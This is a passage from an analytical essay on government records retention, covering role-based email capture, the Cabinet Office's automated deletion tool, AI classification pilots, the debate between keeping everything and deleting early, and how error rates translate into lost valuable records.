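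Defenders of Capstone reply that important messages nearly always reach a senior inbox. A 2024 pilot in Ireland's department for tourism, culture and sport tested this, and informed the Irish National Archives' *Guidance on using capstone method for managing email* (2025). Archivists examined a large sample of retired staff's mailboxes, in grades from service officers, who staff reception desks and deliver post, to executive officers, the first level of management. They found rotas, room bookings and routine correspondence, but no policy or decision-making records. Everything they found was likely to be in senior colleagues' mailboxes as well.

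This is useful evidence about ordinary mailboxes, but a sample can easily miss a rare warning. If archivists examined 200 random mailboxes and found nothing important, as many as 1.5% of all such mailboxes could still hold something important, at the usual 95% confidence level. A department for tourism and culture also probably receives fewer safety warnings than one that builds bridges.

The Irish National Archives applied the result cautiously. It wants departments to keep the mailboxes of everyone from higher executive officer upwards, a much lower threshold than the American one. Departments can apply for permission to delete the mailboxes of lower grades. The Archives assumes that people's email matches their job descriptions, but it advises departments to consult it about technical staff, so the engineer's mailbox might well be kept under the Irish policy.

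NARA's 2026 draft, which would narrow the American list, sets no percentage for "substantially captured". Even if 95% of a regional director's messages also appeared in a superior's account, the other 5% would include every warning the director received but did not pass on.

### Why a known gap may be acceptable

Someone can accept that the rule would lose the engineer's email and still prefer it, because everyone can find out in advance which records will be kept. The engineer could look up the ministry's rule, see that her manager's mailbox is temporary, and copy her warning to someone whose mailbox is permanent. The inquiry could see which accounts the ministry had deleted, and would know that finding no complaints in the senior mailboxes doesn't prove that nobody complained.

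The rule is also easy to audit. One person could read all 19,500 American positions in about 54 hours, at ten seconds each, and an auditor can check that an agency still holds the account for each one without opening a message. An auditor could not check millions of separate decisions about emails that way.

Deciding by office or role also makes it hard to manipulate how individual records are classified. A minister who regrets an email cannot ask for it to be relabelled as trivial, because nobody labels individual emails. An agency that wanted to get rid of a particular message would need NARA's approval to remove a whole position from a published list.

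However, removing personal and trivial messages from permanent accounts weakens this protection. Jason Baron, the former NARA litigation director whose ideas lay behind Capstone, suggested giving account holders a period to identify such messages themselves. The Irish guidance likewise asks departing staff to remove personal emails from mailboxes the department will keep. Both arrangements again rely on judging individual documents, and leave that judgement to the person with the strongest reason to misuse it. Software or a records manager could remove the messages instead and keep a list of them.

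A predictable rule is also easier to evade. Officials who know that their email will be kept permanently can telephone instead, or use a chat program that deletes messages on a timer.

### Adding software that reads the contents

Role-based rules determine what an institution keeps, but people must still search the large, disorderly accounts that result. Baron told Melendez (2026), in *History depends on records that weren't built to last*, that people who request US government records can wait years, sometimes more than a decade, for a complete response. He has explored using AI to flag passages for the people who handle these requests. Software can also group the messages in an account by project, which would provide some of the organisation that Lappin and colleagues gave up.

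A program could also correct a badly chosen band. *AI Insights* proposes that it assess each site or account for its importance to the organisation, its influence on later decisions, its legal and financial risk, and the level of decisions made there. Staff would train the program on examples and set the weights. Records managers could then review thousands of proposed bands instead of billions of files. But if the department fixed the share of sites in each band, the bottom 40% would get the short retention period even in a year when they held something important.

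The engineer's email needs a different safeguard. Shortly before an agency deletes its temporary accounts, software could search them for warnings, objections and reports of wrongdoing, and copy those to a permanent store. The American schedule already lets agencies mark individual messages as permanent. If 5,000 temporary accounts each received 10,000 emails a year, and the software picked out one in a thousand, the agency would keep 50,000 of the 50 million emails and delete the rest on schedule. Emails copied by mistake would take up a little storage, and any warnings the software missed would be deleted, as they would have been under the role-based rule alone.

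That holds only if the software can add messages to those being kept but never remove any. *AI Insights* also suggests exploring a shorter retention period for messages that an email program's filter moves out of the main inbox. In a permanent account, a mistake by that filter would destroy a message that the role-based rule would have kept, and the filter might well move an unexpected note from an unknown junior engineer.

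Searching everyone's email also intrudes on privacy. In the Irish pilot, archivists found large amounts of personal correspondence in junior staff's mailboxes, including photographs of children who had no connection with the department. A rescue program would have to go through all of it to find one email about bolts, and the agency would need a rule for deleting any personal material it copied by mistake.

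## The case for letting software sort the files

A program that can search every mailbox for one warning can also sort everything else in them. Many records managers now want software to do this, mainly because nobody else will do the sorting. The British Cabinet Office has gone further than most institutions, and has published both its argument for doing so and an account of how its tool works.

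*Conquering the Digital Heap* (2023), a post by David Canning, the Cabinet Office's head of records, gives the example of an old system that held over 11 million files. *Cabinet Office taps data analytics firm for 'spring clean'* (Trendall, 2023) describes what appears to be the same system, called Apollo, which the department had shut down and whose files came in 170 formats. Canning's team estimated that one person would need 59 years to read them all, and that 59 people could do it in a year for more than £2 million. That works out to about half a minute per file. Canning called human review on this scale "laughably impractical". He argued that keeping everything would only postpone the cost, because staff would still have to check the files for sensitive material before the archive could take them.

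Supporters also argue that an unsorted file is as good as lost. Anahera Morehu, New Zealand's chief archivist, wrote that without record keeping there is "just memory and opinion", and Archives New Zealand thought gaps in the government's memory were inevitable if people went on sorting by hand. In an article by the Cabinet Office (2023), Canning compared unmanaged collections to fatbergs, the lumps of grease that block drains. Treating unsorted files as lost overstates the problem, since an unsorted record may still be found, unlike a deleted one. But an inquiry with a deadline can easily miss one record among 11 million files, in which case the record's survival is of little use to the inquiry.

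Software is also easier to test than people are. According to the Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review*, the tool's entry in a public register of government algorithms, the department's human reviewers were fairly accurate but sometimes subjective. Reviewers often did not record why they had destroyed a file, so the department never knew how often they were wrong. A team can run a program on files that experts have already labelled, count its mistakes and adjust it before deleting anything.

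### How the Cabinet Office's tool works

Canning told a conference that his team had "turned the decision making process of a human being into an algorithm", Think Digital Partners reported. Archivists still go through the top-level folders themselves first, removing any that plainly hold redundant, obsolete or trivial material. They then remove formats they don't expect to contain anything valuable, and the tool sorts what remains.

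The tool needs more evidence to propose deleting some types of file than others, because some types are more likely to be valuable. From experience and samples, staff knew that about 15% or more of the files were valuable among types such as PDFs and scanned images, but no more than 1% among types such as icons and database files.

The evidence comes from the lexicon. Canning's team studied historic files and concluded that valuable documents contain characteristic words and phrases, and that ROT contains different ones. They listed both kinds and gave each term a weight. The tool searches for the terms in a file's name, its folder path and, if it can read the file, its text. The register entry describes rules that amount to these:

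| Kind of file | The tool proposes deletion if it finds |
|---|---|
| Empty, or a text document with no words in it | nothing further |
| Unreadable, of a type that often holds records (a scanned PDF) | a ROT term and no value term in the name or path |
| Unreadable, of a type that seldom does (a database file) | a ROT term, or no value term, in the name or path |
| Readable, of a type that often holds records (an email) | a ROT term and no value term |
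| Readable, of a type that seldom does (a web page) | no value term |
| An exported mailbox (.pst) | the tool always keeps these |

The tool can therefore propose deleting a scanned PDF based on its name. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a file called "RE inv: August workshop".

The tool also scores each file with Elasticsearch, a search engine that ranks documents by how well they match a search. The team searches for ROT, so the files most likely to be worthless rank highest. A file scores higher the more often a search term appears in it. Terms that few files contain count for more, and a word like "the", which nearly every file contains, counts for almost nothing. A term also counts for more in a short text than in a long one, which gives words in file names extra influence. Staff look at samples of files with different scores and choose a threshold.

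They have to tune the lexicon for each new collection because office vocabulary changes. A term that marked a document as valuable in 2005 may not do so in 2023. To test a version, they label a random sample by hand, usually 10% of the files, or 1,000 files if the collection is too large for that. If the tool wrongly marks 1% or more for deletion, they must tune it further.

### One email through the tool

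Suppose the engineer who noticed the weak bolts had saved her email as "Quick question" in a shared folder, "Bridge repair/Misc", that had no retention label. The Cabinet Office collects documents more than seven years old from its teams in an annual "spring clean". If the ministry did the same, the email would reach the tool in spring 2033, shortly before the bridge fails. It reads: "Sorry to bother you with admin stuff. The bolts going in are grade 8.8 and the drawings ask for 10.9. Is that right? I've also attached the template for the site diary."

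Emails often hold records, so the tool must find a ROT term and no value term before an email qualifies for deletion. "Admin", "stuff" and "template" are ROT terms in the Cabinet Office's example. Suppose the value terms include "minister", "contract" and "safety". None of these appears in the email, its name or its path, so it qualifies for deletion.

A simplified score multiplies the number of times each term appears by the logarithm of its rarity, which is the total number of files divided by the number containing the term. In a collection of a million files, the sum might look like this:

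| Term | Times in the email | Files containing it | Rarity (base-10 log) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| admin | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| stuff | 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| template | 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |

Five points divided by 32 words is about 0.16 per word. If staff had set the threshold at 0.05, the tool would propose deleting the email. The same three words in a 5,000-word report would score 0.001, so the tool would not propose deleting the report. Elasticsearch's formula is more complicated, and the team's weights would change the totals, but length and rarity affect the score in the same way.

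If the engineer had called the bolts a safety problem, the email would have contained a value term and would not have met the rule for deletion. It would also have survived inside an exported mailbox. Junior staff who raise a problem tentatively probably use fewer of the words that a lexicon counts as important, so their warnings are more likely to be deleted than formal complaints.

People still have to approve the deletion. An archivist reviews a report of the proposed deletions and tests the results, the departmental records officer gives permission by email, and an operator runs the command, after which nobody can recover the files. The Cabinet Office says retention and deletion therefore remain human decisions, which is true of the batch as a whole. But it also estimates that one person can review at most 200,000 documents a year, so reading its first batch of deletions would have taken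 one reviewer more than eight years. The officer who approved that batch was relying on the method and the samples.

### What the Cabinet Office reports

The department's governance board approved the lexicon on 30 June 2022. On 22 July staff permanently deleted the first 1,663,180 files. By early 2024 the tool had reviewed 5.1 million files. The Cabinet Office says its pilot was at least 99.4% accurate, while people had an error rate of about 1% in its own tests.

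According to UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal*, Canning said the algorithm had outperformed humans "by a considerable margin". On the department's figures, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. The number of valuable files lost through the remaining errors depends on how many the collection held.

The savings are easier to believe. The department says it reviewed in one year what would have taken one person 59 years, at a fraction of the cost. Trendall reports a £500,000 contract in 2023 to extend the work, far less than the £2 million that reading the files would have cost. *AI Insights* says the model took several years to build but has saved more time than that.

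However, volume is a much stronger argument for automating the old backlog than for automating the work that follows it. The Cabinet Office expected its teams to hand over about 30,000 to 80,000 files a year once it had dealt with the backlog. At its own rate of 200,000 files a year per reviewer, one person could read a year's files in two to five months. The office could use the tool to propose deletions and still have somebody open every file.

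Those files are only a small part of what the department stores. Canning said that its digital objects, which include emails and databases, rose from 305 million in 2018-19 to 634 million in 2021-22, then fell to 630 million the next year. He presented the end of this growth as an early result of the algorithm, but other controls probably caused most of the change, because the total had been growing by about 110 million a year and the first deletions removed fewer than 2 million.

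### Learning from labelled files

The Cabinet Office team considered machine learning but rejected it for practical reasons. It had too few labelled files to train a classifier, lacked the expertise, and faced limits on hiring. Software that groups similar files without labels could have produced clusters, but could not have identified which ones to keep. *AI Insights* adds that rules written by people tend to be more predictable and easier to explain. But a lexicon shares a weakness with a trained classifier, because the team found its value terms by studying historic files, so they reflect what earlier staff thought worth keeping.

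Two pilots in New South Wales show how a trained classifier sorts files. State Archives NSW's *Case Study* (2018) describes the first, which a small team ran in late 2017 with free software, no budget and about 100 lines of code. The team took files that people had already sorted, extracted the text, and removed formatting and very common words. It then counted how often each word from a fixed vocabulary appeared in each file. It weighted the counts by rarity, much as Elasticsearch does, but then had the program learn which words mattered from three-quarters of the files, using their existing labels. The team tested the program on the remaining quarter.

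A simple method that treats each word as separate evidence put at most 69% of the test files in the right class, and a small neural network reached 84%. But the state's schedule already marked all 8,784 files in the pilot for permanent keeping, so the pilot tested sorting among 23 classes of valuable record, not separating valuable files from worthless ones. The labels also came from folders, with only a few documents sampled, so some of the program's errors may have been misfiled documents.

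The second pilot, in June and July 2018, used 86,453 documents from the state's Department of Premier and Cabinet. According to NSW State Archives' *Case Study* (2018), the first runs scored 97% and 91%, which made the team suspicious. Almost two-thirds of the files turned out to belong to a single class, so a program could score well by giving nearly everything the same label. Without that class, precision fell to 68% and recall to 60%. Precision rose to 79% and recall to 69% when the team also dropped classes with fewer than 200 files, which had too few examples for the program to learn from.

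That is a serious limitation for overseers, since the records an inquiry wants are often of rare kinds. The NSW State Archives team concluded that agencies must "do a lot of digital sentencing before we can benefit from automated sentencing". Sentencing is the Australian term for matching records to a schedule. An agency with a large unsorted backlog usually hasn't done this.

New Zealand's trial in 2022 also depended on labelled examples. Microsoft and Amazon each built a system for Archives New Zealand, without charge, using about 1,400 records from the 1990s on how the agriculture ministry prepared its computers for the year 2000. Microsoft's system matched 35-45% of records to the right class of the schedule after training on 100 documents, and 75-85% after training on 1,000. Amazon's reached 88% in its fifth version. The records all concerned one project, so the results are weak evidence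 of how either system would handle a drive that holds every kind of business. Archives New Zealand also found that software could not apply some of its schedules at all, because the events that start the retention period were defined for a person working with paper.

### Giving a language model the schedule

A language model needs no labelled examples to sort files if it has a written description of each class. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes a system that sorts documents into 72 types from human-written descriptions, for lawyers examining a company before its sale. The lawyers can change the types for each deal without retraining anything. Retention schedules already consist of classes and descriptions, so an agency could use them in much the same way. Feith, which sells records software to US agencies, has a product that matches each record against the agency's own schedule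 and NARA's general ones, lists the reasons for the match, and then applies the disposal rule.

A model given a line such as "correspondence about defects in construction work" could probably recognise the engineer's question about bolt grades as a warning, even though the words "defect" and "safety" never appear in the email. A classifier trained on examples would do so only if they included similar emails.

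New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, compared the two approaches on its own public records, 32,000 of which needed appraisal. Watkins and Twist, in *Can AI appraise Te Papa’s public records?*, first used a program that matched words in the museum's catalogue to words in the schedules. It did badly because the catalogue and the schedules shared little vocabulary, and because "donation" could mean money in one and an object in the other. They then gave the schedules to an OpenAI model, which confidently returned classes that did not exist. Simplifying the layout of the schedules helped a great deal, as did clearer instructions, hints from a keyword search, and a check that made the model try again if it invented a class.

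The success rate rose to about 75%. The model handled 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about NZ$12, so all 32,000 would have cost less than NZ$400. Newer models would probably score higher, but Watkins and Twist stopped because the model could not judge what its choices meant for the museum's researchers or its relations with other institutions. Similar records could fit either of two classes, one that kept them at the museum and another that sent them to the national archive.

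An agency could also combine the methods. *HIRA* (2026) tests a system that finds labelled documents similar to each new one and has a language model check about 40% of the results. People's corrections are added to the collection it searches. On a public set of tobacco-industry documents, the system scored 0.94 on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts rare categories as heavily as common ones, 17.4 points better than a language model alone. On 30,233 trade-finance documents in 80 categories, many of them nearly synonymous, it reached 0.85 after people had corrected 1,945 documents. A records office could probably manage that much checking, and the corrections would show where the schedule was ambiguous.

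Language models can also replace records instead of sorting them. *AI Insights* suggests, as an idea for experiment, that a department might one day keep a daily summary of each person's chat messages and then routinely delete many of the messages. If the engineer had raised the bolts in a chat message that was later deleted, an inquiry would have at most the model's sentence about it.

### When several rules fit

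A file may match more than one line of a schedule, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Castlepoint, an Australian product, extracts key phrases from every item, finds all the classes they could match, and applies the one with the longest retention period. If the engineer's email matched both "routine correspondence, two years" and "construction contracts, six years after completion", Castlepoint would apply the second. A wrong match to a class with a shorter period therefore doesn't lead to early deletion, as long as the software also finds the right class.

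This rule leads institutions to keep too much, particularly long documents that touch on many subjects, and data protection law limits how much of this excess they can accept when it includes personal information. American agencies may not always be free to follow the rule, because the law normally requires the shorter period when a record falls under both an agency's schedule and a general one. Castlepoint's makers advise customers not to automate disposal, or the deletion of everything that looks like ROT, because a later public inquiry may make a trivial record important.

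### Live systems

The Cabinet Office tool works on files that people have finished with. Software that labels files while staff are still using them could catch mistakes earlier, because the author is there to correct them. Microsoft already sells such software. According to its *Get started with trainable classifiers*, an administrator collects 50 to 500 examples of the kind of document the classifier should recognise, then tests it, ideally on at least 50 documents that belong and 150 that don't. The organisation can then set the system to apply a retention label automatically to whatever the classifier recognises, although Microsoft notes that classifiers can't process encrypted items.

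In November 2025, *AI Insights* reported experiments with these classifiers in UK government but no known mature use. Departments had made more progress with old systems, where records managers control the whole process. In a live system, a department's own software may conflict with the supplier's next update, and testing it on people's email raises security and privacy problems. *AI Insights* recommends that departments choose their error limits before they start building, for example less than 1% of valuable items wrongly marked as ROT and perhaps 5% of ROT wrongly kept.

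Accounts published since then mostly describe plans. In May 2026 a US Defense Department official said his office wanted AI agents to file records, apply its schedules and carry out legal holds, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026), a report on a panel sponsored by a software company. The agents would also monitor people's writing and suggest file numbers, so that someone drafting an international agreement could click on a suggestion and carry on. David Bearman's similar idea from the 1990s failed because it took too much effort. It might work if it took only one click, although people also tend to accept whatever a computer suggests.

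At the same event, a State Department official said AI already reviewed diplomatic cables for declassification faster and more consistently than a human team. That software helps decide who may see a cable and does not affect whether the department keeps it.

*AI for accountability*, from UKRI, the British government's research funding agency, reports that an AI system is now part of routine work at the Cabinet Office and that other major departments have adopted it. It puts the savings at £2.2 million, plus £200,000 a year. But it describes a project on sensitivity review, which the Cabinet Office says its disposal tool should not do, so it isn't clear which software the other departments are using. It also reports that the system can review over 11 million records in a cycle, while the Cabinet Office's entry put the number reviewed by early 2024 at 5.1 million.

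Some organisations seem to be moving away from automatic labelling. In IDM's *Why AI won't save your records program*, Nigel Carruthers-Taylor, a retired records consultant, cites a survey in which the share of organisations using Microsoft's Purview tools for governance fell from 50% to 40%. He thinks software fails when nobody has first worked out categories that match how people work. He once persuaded an agency to build such categories, but its IT team called them "too complex and old school" and told the AI to classify the existing files as they were. He says very little progress followed.

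## The cases for keeping everything and for deleting early

Institutions that can't sort their files well could instead keep every file and rely on search, or delete nearly everything after a short, fixed period. Both policies have serious defenders, and their disagreement is clearest over records about vulnerable people.

Suppose an asylum office interviews 20,000 people a year. In 2026 one of them, a journalist, describes how she escaped arrest, and names her town and the cousin who hid her there for a month. The interpreter translates "summoned by the police" as "invited by the police", so the interviewer concludes that she was never in danger, and the office refuses her claim. In 2040 a court finds that the interpreter made the same mistake in hundreds of interviews. If the office still has the recording, she can prove what she said.

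But suppose that in 2035 somebody copies the database and sells it to the government she fled. The police can now learn from the recording that her cousin hid her, and the cousin still lives in the town. A later government in the country that interviewed her could also use the file to find and deport her, and no security system would prevent that, because the government would already own the data.

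Risks like these build up over time. If a thief has a 1% chance of copying the database each year, an interview kept for two years has about a 2% chance of exposure, and one kept for 30 years has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰). The chance that she will need the recording also grows the longer the office keeps it.

### Keeping everything

Terry Cook had taught archivists to judge government functions before files. But he proposed that archives keep every digital file people deposit with them, according to *Born-digital archives at the Wellcome Library* (2016), an article about two scientists' hard drives. He reasoned that storage was getting cheaper and that researchers could find what they wanted with search engines and good descriptions. His proposal covers only files that reach an archive, so keeping everything would also require departments to stop deleting files.

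*Can we keep everything?* (Yeo, 2019) explains that archivists traditionally gave two reasons for destroying records: storage was expensive, and trivial papers made important ones hard to find. The cost of storage hardly matters to the asylum office. Ten years of transcripts, at 10,000 words each, would take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Three-hour sound recordings of the same interviews would take up about 17 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

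The main argument for keeping everything is that nobody can predict what people will want to know. Moss, Thomas and Gollins, in *The Reconfiguration of the Archive as Data to Be Mined*, write that "everything is potentially of interest", including what archivists destroy. They describe a nineteenth-century British official who judged a mass of old papers in a London cellar worthless. A fishmonger bought almost nine tons of them to wrap fish. Antiquaries soon noticed the wrapping, and most of the papers are now in library manuscript collections.

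Moss and his co-authors also expect historians to analyse large collections by computer more often, so a file that is dull on its own may still be useful as part of the collection. They want archivists to consider what researchers' tools can do before deciding what to destroy, but they don't propose keeping everything.

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, holds a similar view. His 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History*, describes how US archivists dealt with 27 million State Department records that they thought they could not review. They looked at 200 of the almost six million documents on passports, visas and citizenship. They did not choose the 200 at random, and in most cases they decided to delete a whole class before reading the full sample. Even if a random sample of 200 had contained nothing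 valuable, the six million could still have included about 90,000 valuable records.

These were small text files, and millions would have fitted on one hard drive. Connelly thinks researchers could have used them to study global migration. He accepts that archivists have always had to weed out routine papers. But he wants them to keep a proper random sample of any collection they delete, so that later researchers know what was deleted.

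Connelly's concern is also political. In *Declaration of Matthew Connelly*, written for a lawsuit over US presidential records, Connelly (2026) called destroying historical records "the worst form of evasion", because afterwards nobody alive can find out what they contained. He made the same argument about immigration in Truthout's *National Archives Is Destroying Records About Victims of Trump's ICE Policies*, saying the White House was "being allowed to destroy evidence". An asylum interview is evidence about how officials behaved as well as about the applicant, and the officials would often prefer that it not be kept.

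Supporters of keeping everything can answer the privacy objection by closing files instead of deleting them, but closure can last so long that it defeats the purpose of keeping them. Between 1973 and 1975, under Operation Boulder, the FBI investigated tens of thousands of visa applicants only because they had Arabic-sounding surnames. Connelly thinks this history might have been useful after the attacks of September 2001, but when he wrote in 2018 the government was still withholding most of the records, apparently to protect personal information. Moss and colleagues expect archives to close some personal data for up to a hundred years.

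### What keeping costs

The Wellcome Library article rejects Cook's argument about storage because people produce more files as space becomes available, which cancels the savings from cheaper disks. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues make the same point about British government records. Whether growth cancels the savings depends on how fast the collection grows and how fast storage prices fall. If storage gets 15% cheaper each year while the collection grows by 20%, the bill rises by 2% a year (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). If the collection grows by only 10%, the bill falls by 6.5%.

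Upkeep is a better objection to keeping everything than storage, because digital files become unreadable as software changes. One of the Wellcome Library's scientists had put dates after full stops in his file names, and newer systems mistook the dates for file types, so the archivists could not identify some of the formats. Converting files can also damage them. Melendez reports that emails about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had display errors when the US Justice Department released them, apparently because somebody had converted them carelessly.

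Storing data also harms the environment. Hogan, in *The Archive as Dumpster*, argues that storage has material consequences even though data seems weightless. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues cite research by Pendergrass and others, who want archivists to consider the continuing environmental impact when they select records. This is a good reason to delete duplicate videos, but a weak one for deleting interview transcripts small enough to fit on a phone.

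### What data protection law allows

The legal case for deleting early rests on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Under the rule on storage limitation, it may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than those purposes require.

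The asylum office records interviews to decide claims. Once a decision is final and can no longer be challenged, the office must delete or anonymise the recording unless it has another lawful purpose for keeping it. *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that organisations may not hold personal data in reserve for unspecified future purposes. That rules out the main argument for keeping everything, that nobody yet knows what the files will be for.

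The regulation does, however, let an organisation store personal data for longer if it will use the data solely for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, and if it protects the people concerned. Fieldfisher's *Article 89* sets out the safeguards, which include holding no more data than the purpose requires and, where this would not defeat the purpose, replacing names with codes and storing the key separately (pseudonymisation). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed some of the British rules.

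The National Archives' *Data protection* guidance counts selecting records for permanent preservation as part of archiving, so the law lets archivists keep some files about identifiable people. A whole shared drive is much harder to fit into the archiving exception, because the department would probably go on using it for ordinary work and so would not be holding the data solely for archiving. Keeping every file also conflicts with the duty to hold no more personal data than necessary.

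The legal exception could cover the journalist's interview if an archive selected it. But someone would first have to decide that asylum interviews were worth keeping, which is the judgement both policies were meant to avoid.

Deletion also protects people when security fails. In 2010 and 2011 WikiLeaks published 250,000 US diplomatic cables, less than 1% of the State Department's central files for 1973 to 2006. Connelly doesn't think such leaks can replace proper archives, and warns that they could do catastrophic harm to innocent people. If the asylum office deleted interviews after two years, somebody who copied the database in 2035 would get about 40,000 interviews instead of 200,000. That would protect the journalist's cousin, but not the people the office had interviewed most recently.

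### The corporate lawyers' case

Companies have other reasons to delete early. Chase writes in *To Shred or Not to Shred* that businesses large and small adopt document retention policies to protect themselves and their profits. A company with fewer files has less to search when somebody sues it, and its opponents have fewer careless emails to quote.

The leading American case involved Arthur Andersen, once one of the five biggest accounting firms, and its work for the energy company Enron. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* recounts that the firm's officials told employees to follow its retention policy, which required them to destroy documents. The firm knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was about to investigate and would want those documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing an official proceeding.

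In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the firm's conviction because the jury instructions let jurors convict it even if it had meant only to "impede" an investigation and did not know it was doing wrong. Gilbane's *Today's Supreme Court ruling reversing the decision against Arthur Andersen* (2005) quotes the Court's concern that the instructions could cover anyone who innocently persuaded another person to withhold information from the government. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, the Court held that the firm could be guilty only if it was conscious of wrongdoing and had a particular official proceeding in mind.

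The Court recognised that companies commonly have retention policies, partly to keep information from others, including the government. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2005) noted, the Court also said that a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

The Supreme Court reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction, but lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen* warned that nothing in the opinion suggested the firm's conduct would be proper today. Congress had also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created new offences for destroying documents. Law Journal Newsletters' *Electronic Records* (2007) describes the usual practice of placing a legal hold on relevant records once a company reasonably expects an investigation or lawsuit, and continuing to delete everything else.

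Routine deletion is therefore safest for a company that applies its policy consistently, documents it, and stops deleting when it should. But it does nothing for people who don't yet know they have been wronged. If the asylum office deleted recordings two years after a final decision, it would probably destroy the journalist's recording by about 2030, ten years before the court discovered the interpreter's mistake. She would then have no proof, even though nobody had broken the rules.

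The lawyers' argument is also weaker for public bodies. A company can reasonably want to limit what its opponents in court may find, but a government department's overseers act for the public, so making their work harder is not a legitimate aim.

### Why Britain rejected keeping everything

In its 2017 review, *Better Information for Better Government*, the Cabinet Office considered keeping everything and saw benefits. Officials would no longer have to spend time managing files, and analysts would have a large collection to study. Departments already held large unsorted collections, so the Cabinet Office saw no operational reason they could not continue.

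The Cabinet Office rejected keeping everything "largely for legal reasons". Almost any collection would include personal data, and the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, already forbade keeping such data longer than necessary. The GDPR, due to replace it in 2018, would add the risk of significant fines and of a regulator ordering a department to stop using the data. The Cabinet Office also thought the policy conflicted with the Public Records Act, under which it expected departments to transfer records of lasting value and delete the rest.

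These reasons are sound for whole shared drives, but the Cabinet Office's argument was too broad in two ways. It rejected keeping everything without discussing the archiving exception. It also grouped Capstone with keeping everything and doubted that either could work in Britain, though it now keeps its own ministers' mailboxes permanently.

Its practical objection was the cost of moving old files whenever a department changes systems. According to the review, that cost depends mostly on how many systems hold the files, where the files are going and how the department moves them. Deleting half the files in an old system may therefore save little if the department still has to keep the system running.

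The Cabinet Office preferred search and analysis tools, which would help departments find what they needed and delete the rest. But in 2017 a Windows search of a large collection could take days, and even the expensive software lawyers used could not detect when context made a passage sensitive.

### What AI has changed

The old argument that trivial papers make important ones hard to find is much weaker now that language models can search by meaning. Connelly cites a classic study in which people searching by keyword missed four out of five relevant records because they could not guess all the right words. A language model could compare what applicants said in the recordings with what the interpreter told the interviewer, and find the same error in hundreds of cases.

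One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 83 years to read ten years of transcripts. A model could process all 200,000 interviews for about NZ$240,000 if it cost a hundred times as much per interview as Te Papa paid per record.

The Wellcome Library article points out that many people want to browse, and that a vast, disorderly collection puts them off. Winters and Prescott argue in *Negotiating the born-digital* that Google has shaped how people expect to search, with profound effects on their research habits. Models can now summarize folders, according to *AI Insights*, and these summaries would help people who want to browse. Models will still miss things, but if the files still exist, someone can repeat a failed search with a better model.

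AI has also made it easier to review files before release, though less decisively. Connelly estimated in 2018 that the State Department would need over 830 years to review 3% of one year's email at the pace it managed for Hillary Clinton's messages. All of that year's email would take nearly 28,000 years. FCDO Services, which works for the British foreign ministry, now has software that marks possibly sensitive passages and notes the legal ground for withholding them. The 2017 tools could not make this kind of judgement. People would still have to check some of the results, but a department could leave most files closed until somebody asked for them.

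The same advances strengthen the case for deletion. Someone who stole the interviews in 2017 would have needed many readers to find everyone who had helped an applicant escape. Today a language model could probably list the helpers and their towns in a few days. Removing names also protects people less than it used to, because software can match details of a story to news reports or social media posts.

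The law on storage limitation has not become easier to satisfy. A department might once have argued that it kept personal data because it had no practical way to separate the data from important records, but that argument weakens as sorting takes less work.

The safeguards for archiving offer the asylum office a partial solution. The office could transfer finished interviews to an archive that has no role in immigration decisions, give another body the key linking codes to names, and delete its own copies. The journalist could then ask for her recording in 2040. A thief would need to break into two places to get her name, and a future immigration minister would have to overrule two institutions.

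The recording itself would still describe the cousin and the town, though. Editing those details out would protect him, but might remove the evidence the journalist needed. The office could ask applicants whether they want it to keep their interviews after the final decision, but she would then be deciding for her cousin as well.

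## How many valuable records a given error rate loses

An institution that keeps some files and deletes others will misclassify some valuable ones. Suppliers and departments usually report their mistakes as a single percentage, such as 84% accuracy or 0.6% error. To work out how many valuable records have been lost, one also needs to know how many there were and which set of records the percentage was calculated from.

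### The National Archives' test

In the early 2020s, for example, The National Archives tested commercial software from five suppliers, and its staff built a sixth tool from free software as a benchmark. Because the archive's retention rules mainly suit text, Kuppili Venkata and colleagues excluded images and other media, leaving 95,402 files. They held back 18,767 of these to test the in-house tool, and 4,296 of the test files belonged to classes that the archive keeps permanently.

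They tried several methods inside that tool, including Naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes treats each word in a file as a separate piece of evidence. Logistic regression also weighs words but can allow for words that tend to appear together.

| Method | Files labelled correctly | Valuable files found | Valuable files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every file | 77% | 0 | 4,296 |
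| Naive Bayes | 84% | about 1,290 (30%) | about 3,010 |
| Logistic regression | 96% | about 3,870 (90%) | about 430 |

Naive Bayes was 84% accurate, only seven points better than a program that rejects every file. It rejected 70% of the valuable files. Because 98% of the files it marked for preservation were valuable, a manager who checked only those files would have thought it worked well.

Accuracy becomes even less useful as valuable files get rarer. Nearly 23% of the test files were valuable, far more than the 2% to 5% of paper files that departments usually selected. Suppose a department ran the logistic regression model on a million files, 1% of them valuable, and the model did as well as in the test, finding 90% of the valuable files and wrongly keeping 2% of the rest. It would save 9,000 of the 10,000 valuable files, along with 19,800 worthless ones. It would label 97.9% of all the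 files correctly, while a program that rejected every file would label 99% correctly.

The simple in-house tool beat all five commercial products. The best and worst tools differed by 31 percentage points in recall (the share of valuable files found) and 19 in precision (the share of files marked valuable that really were). Much of the difference probably came from training data. People had to label examples by hand on screen for one product, which the archive calls A, so it learned from only 6% of the files. It scored less than 0.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The in-house tool learned from nearly all the files and scored 0.96.

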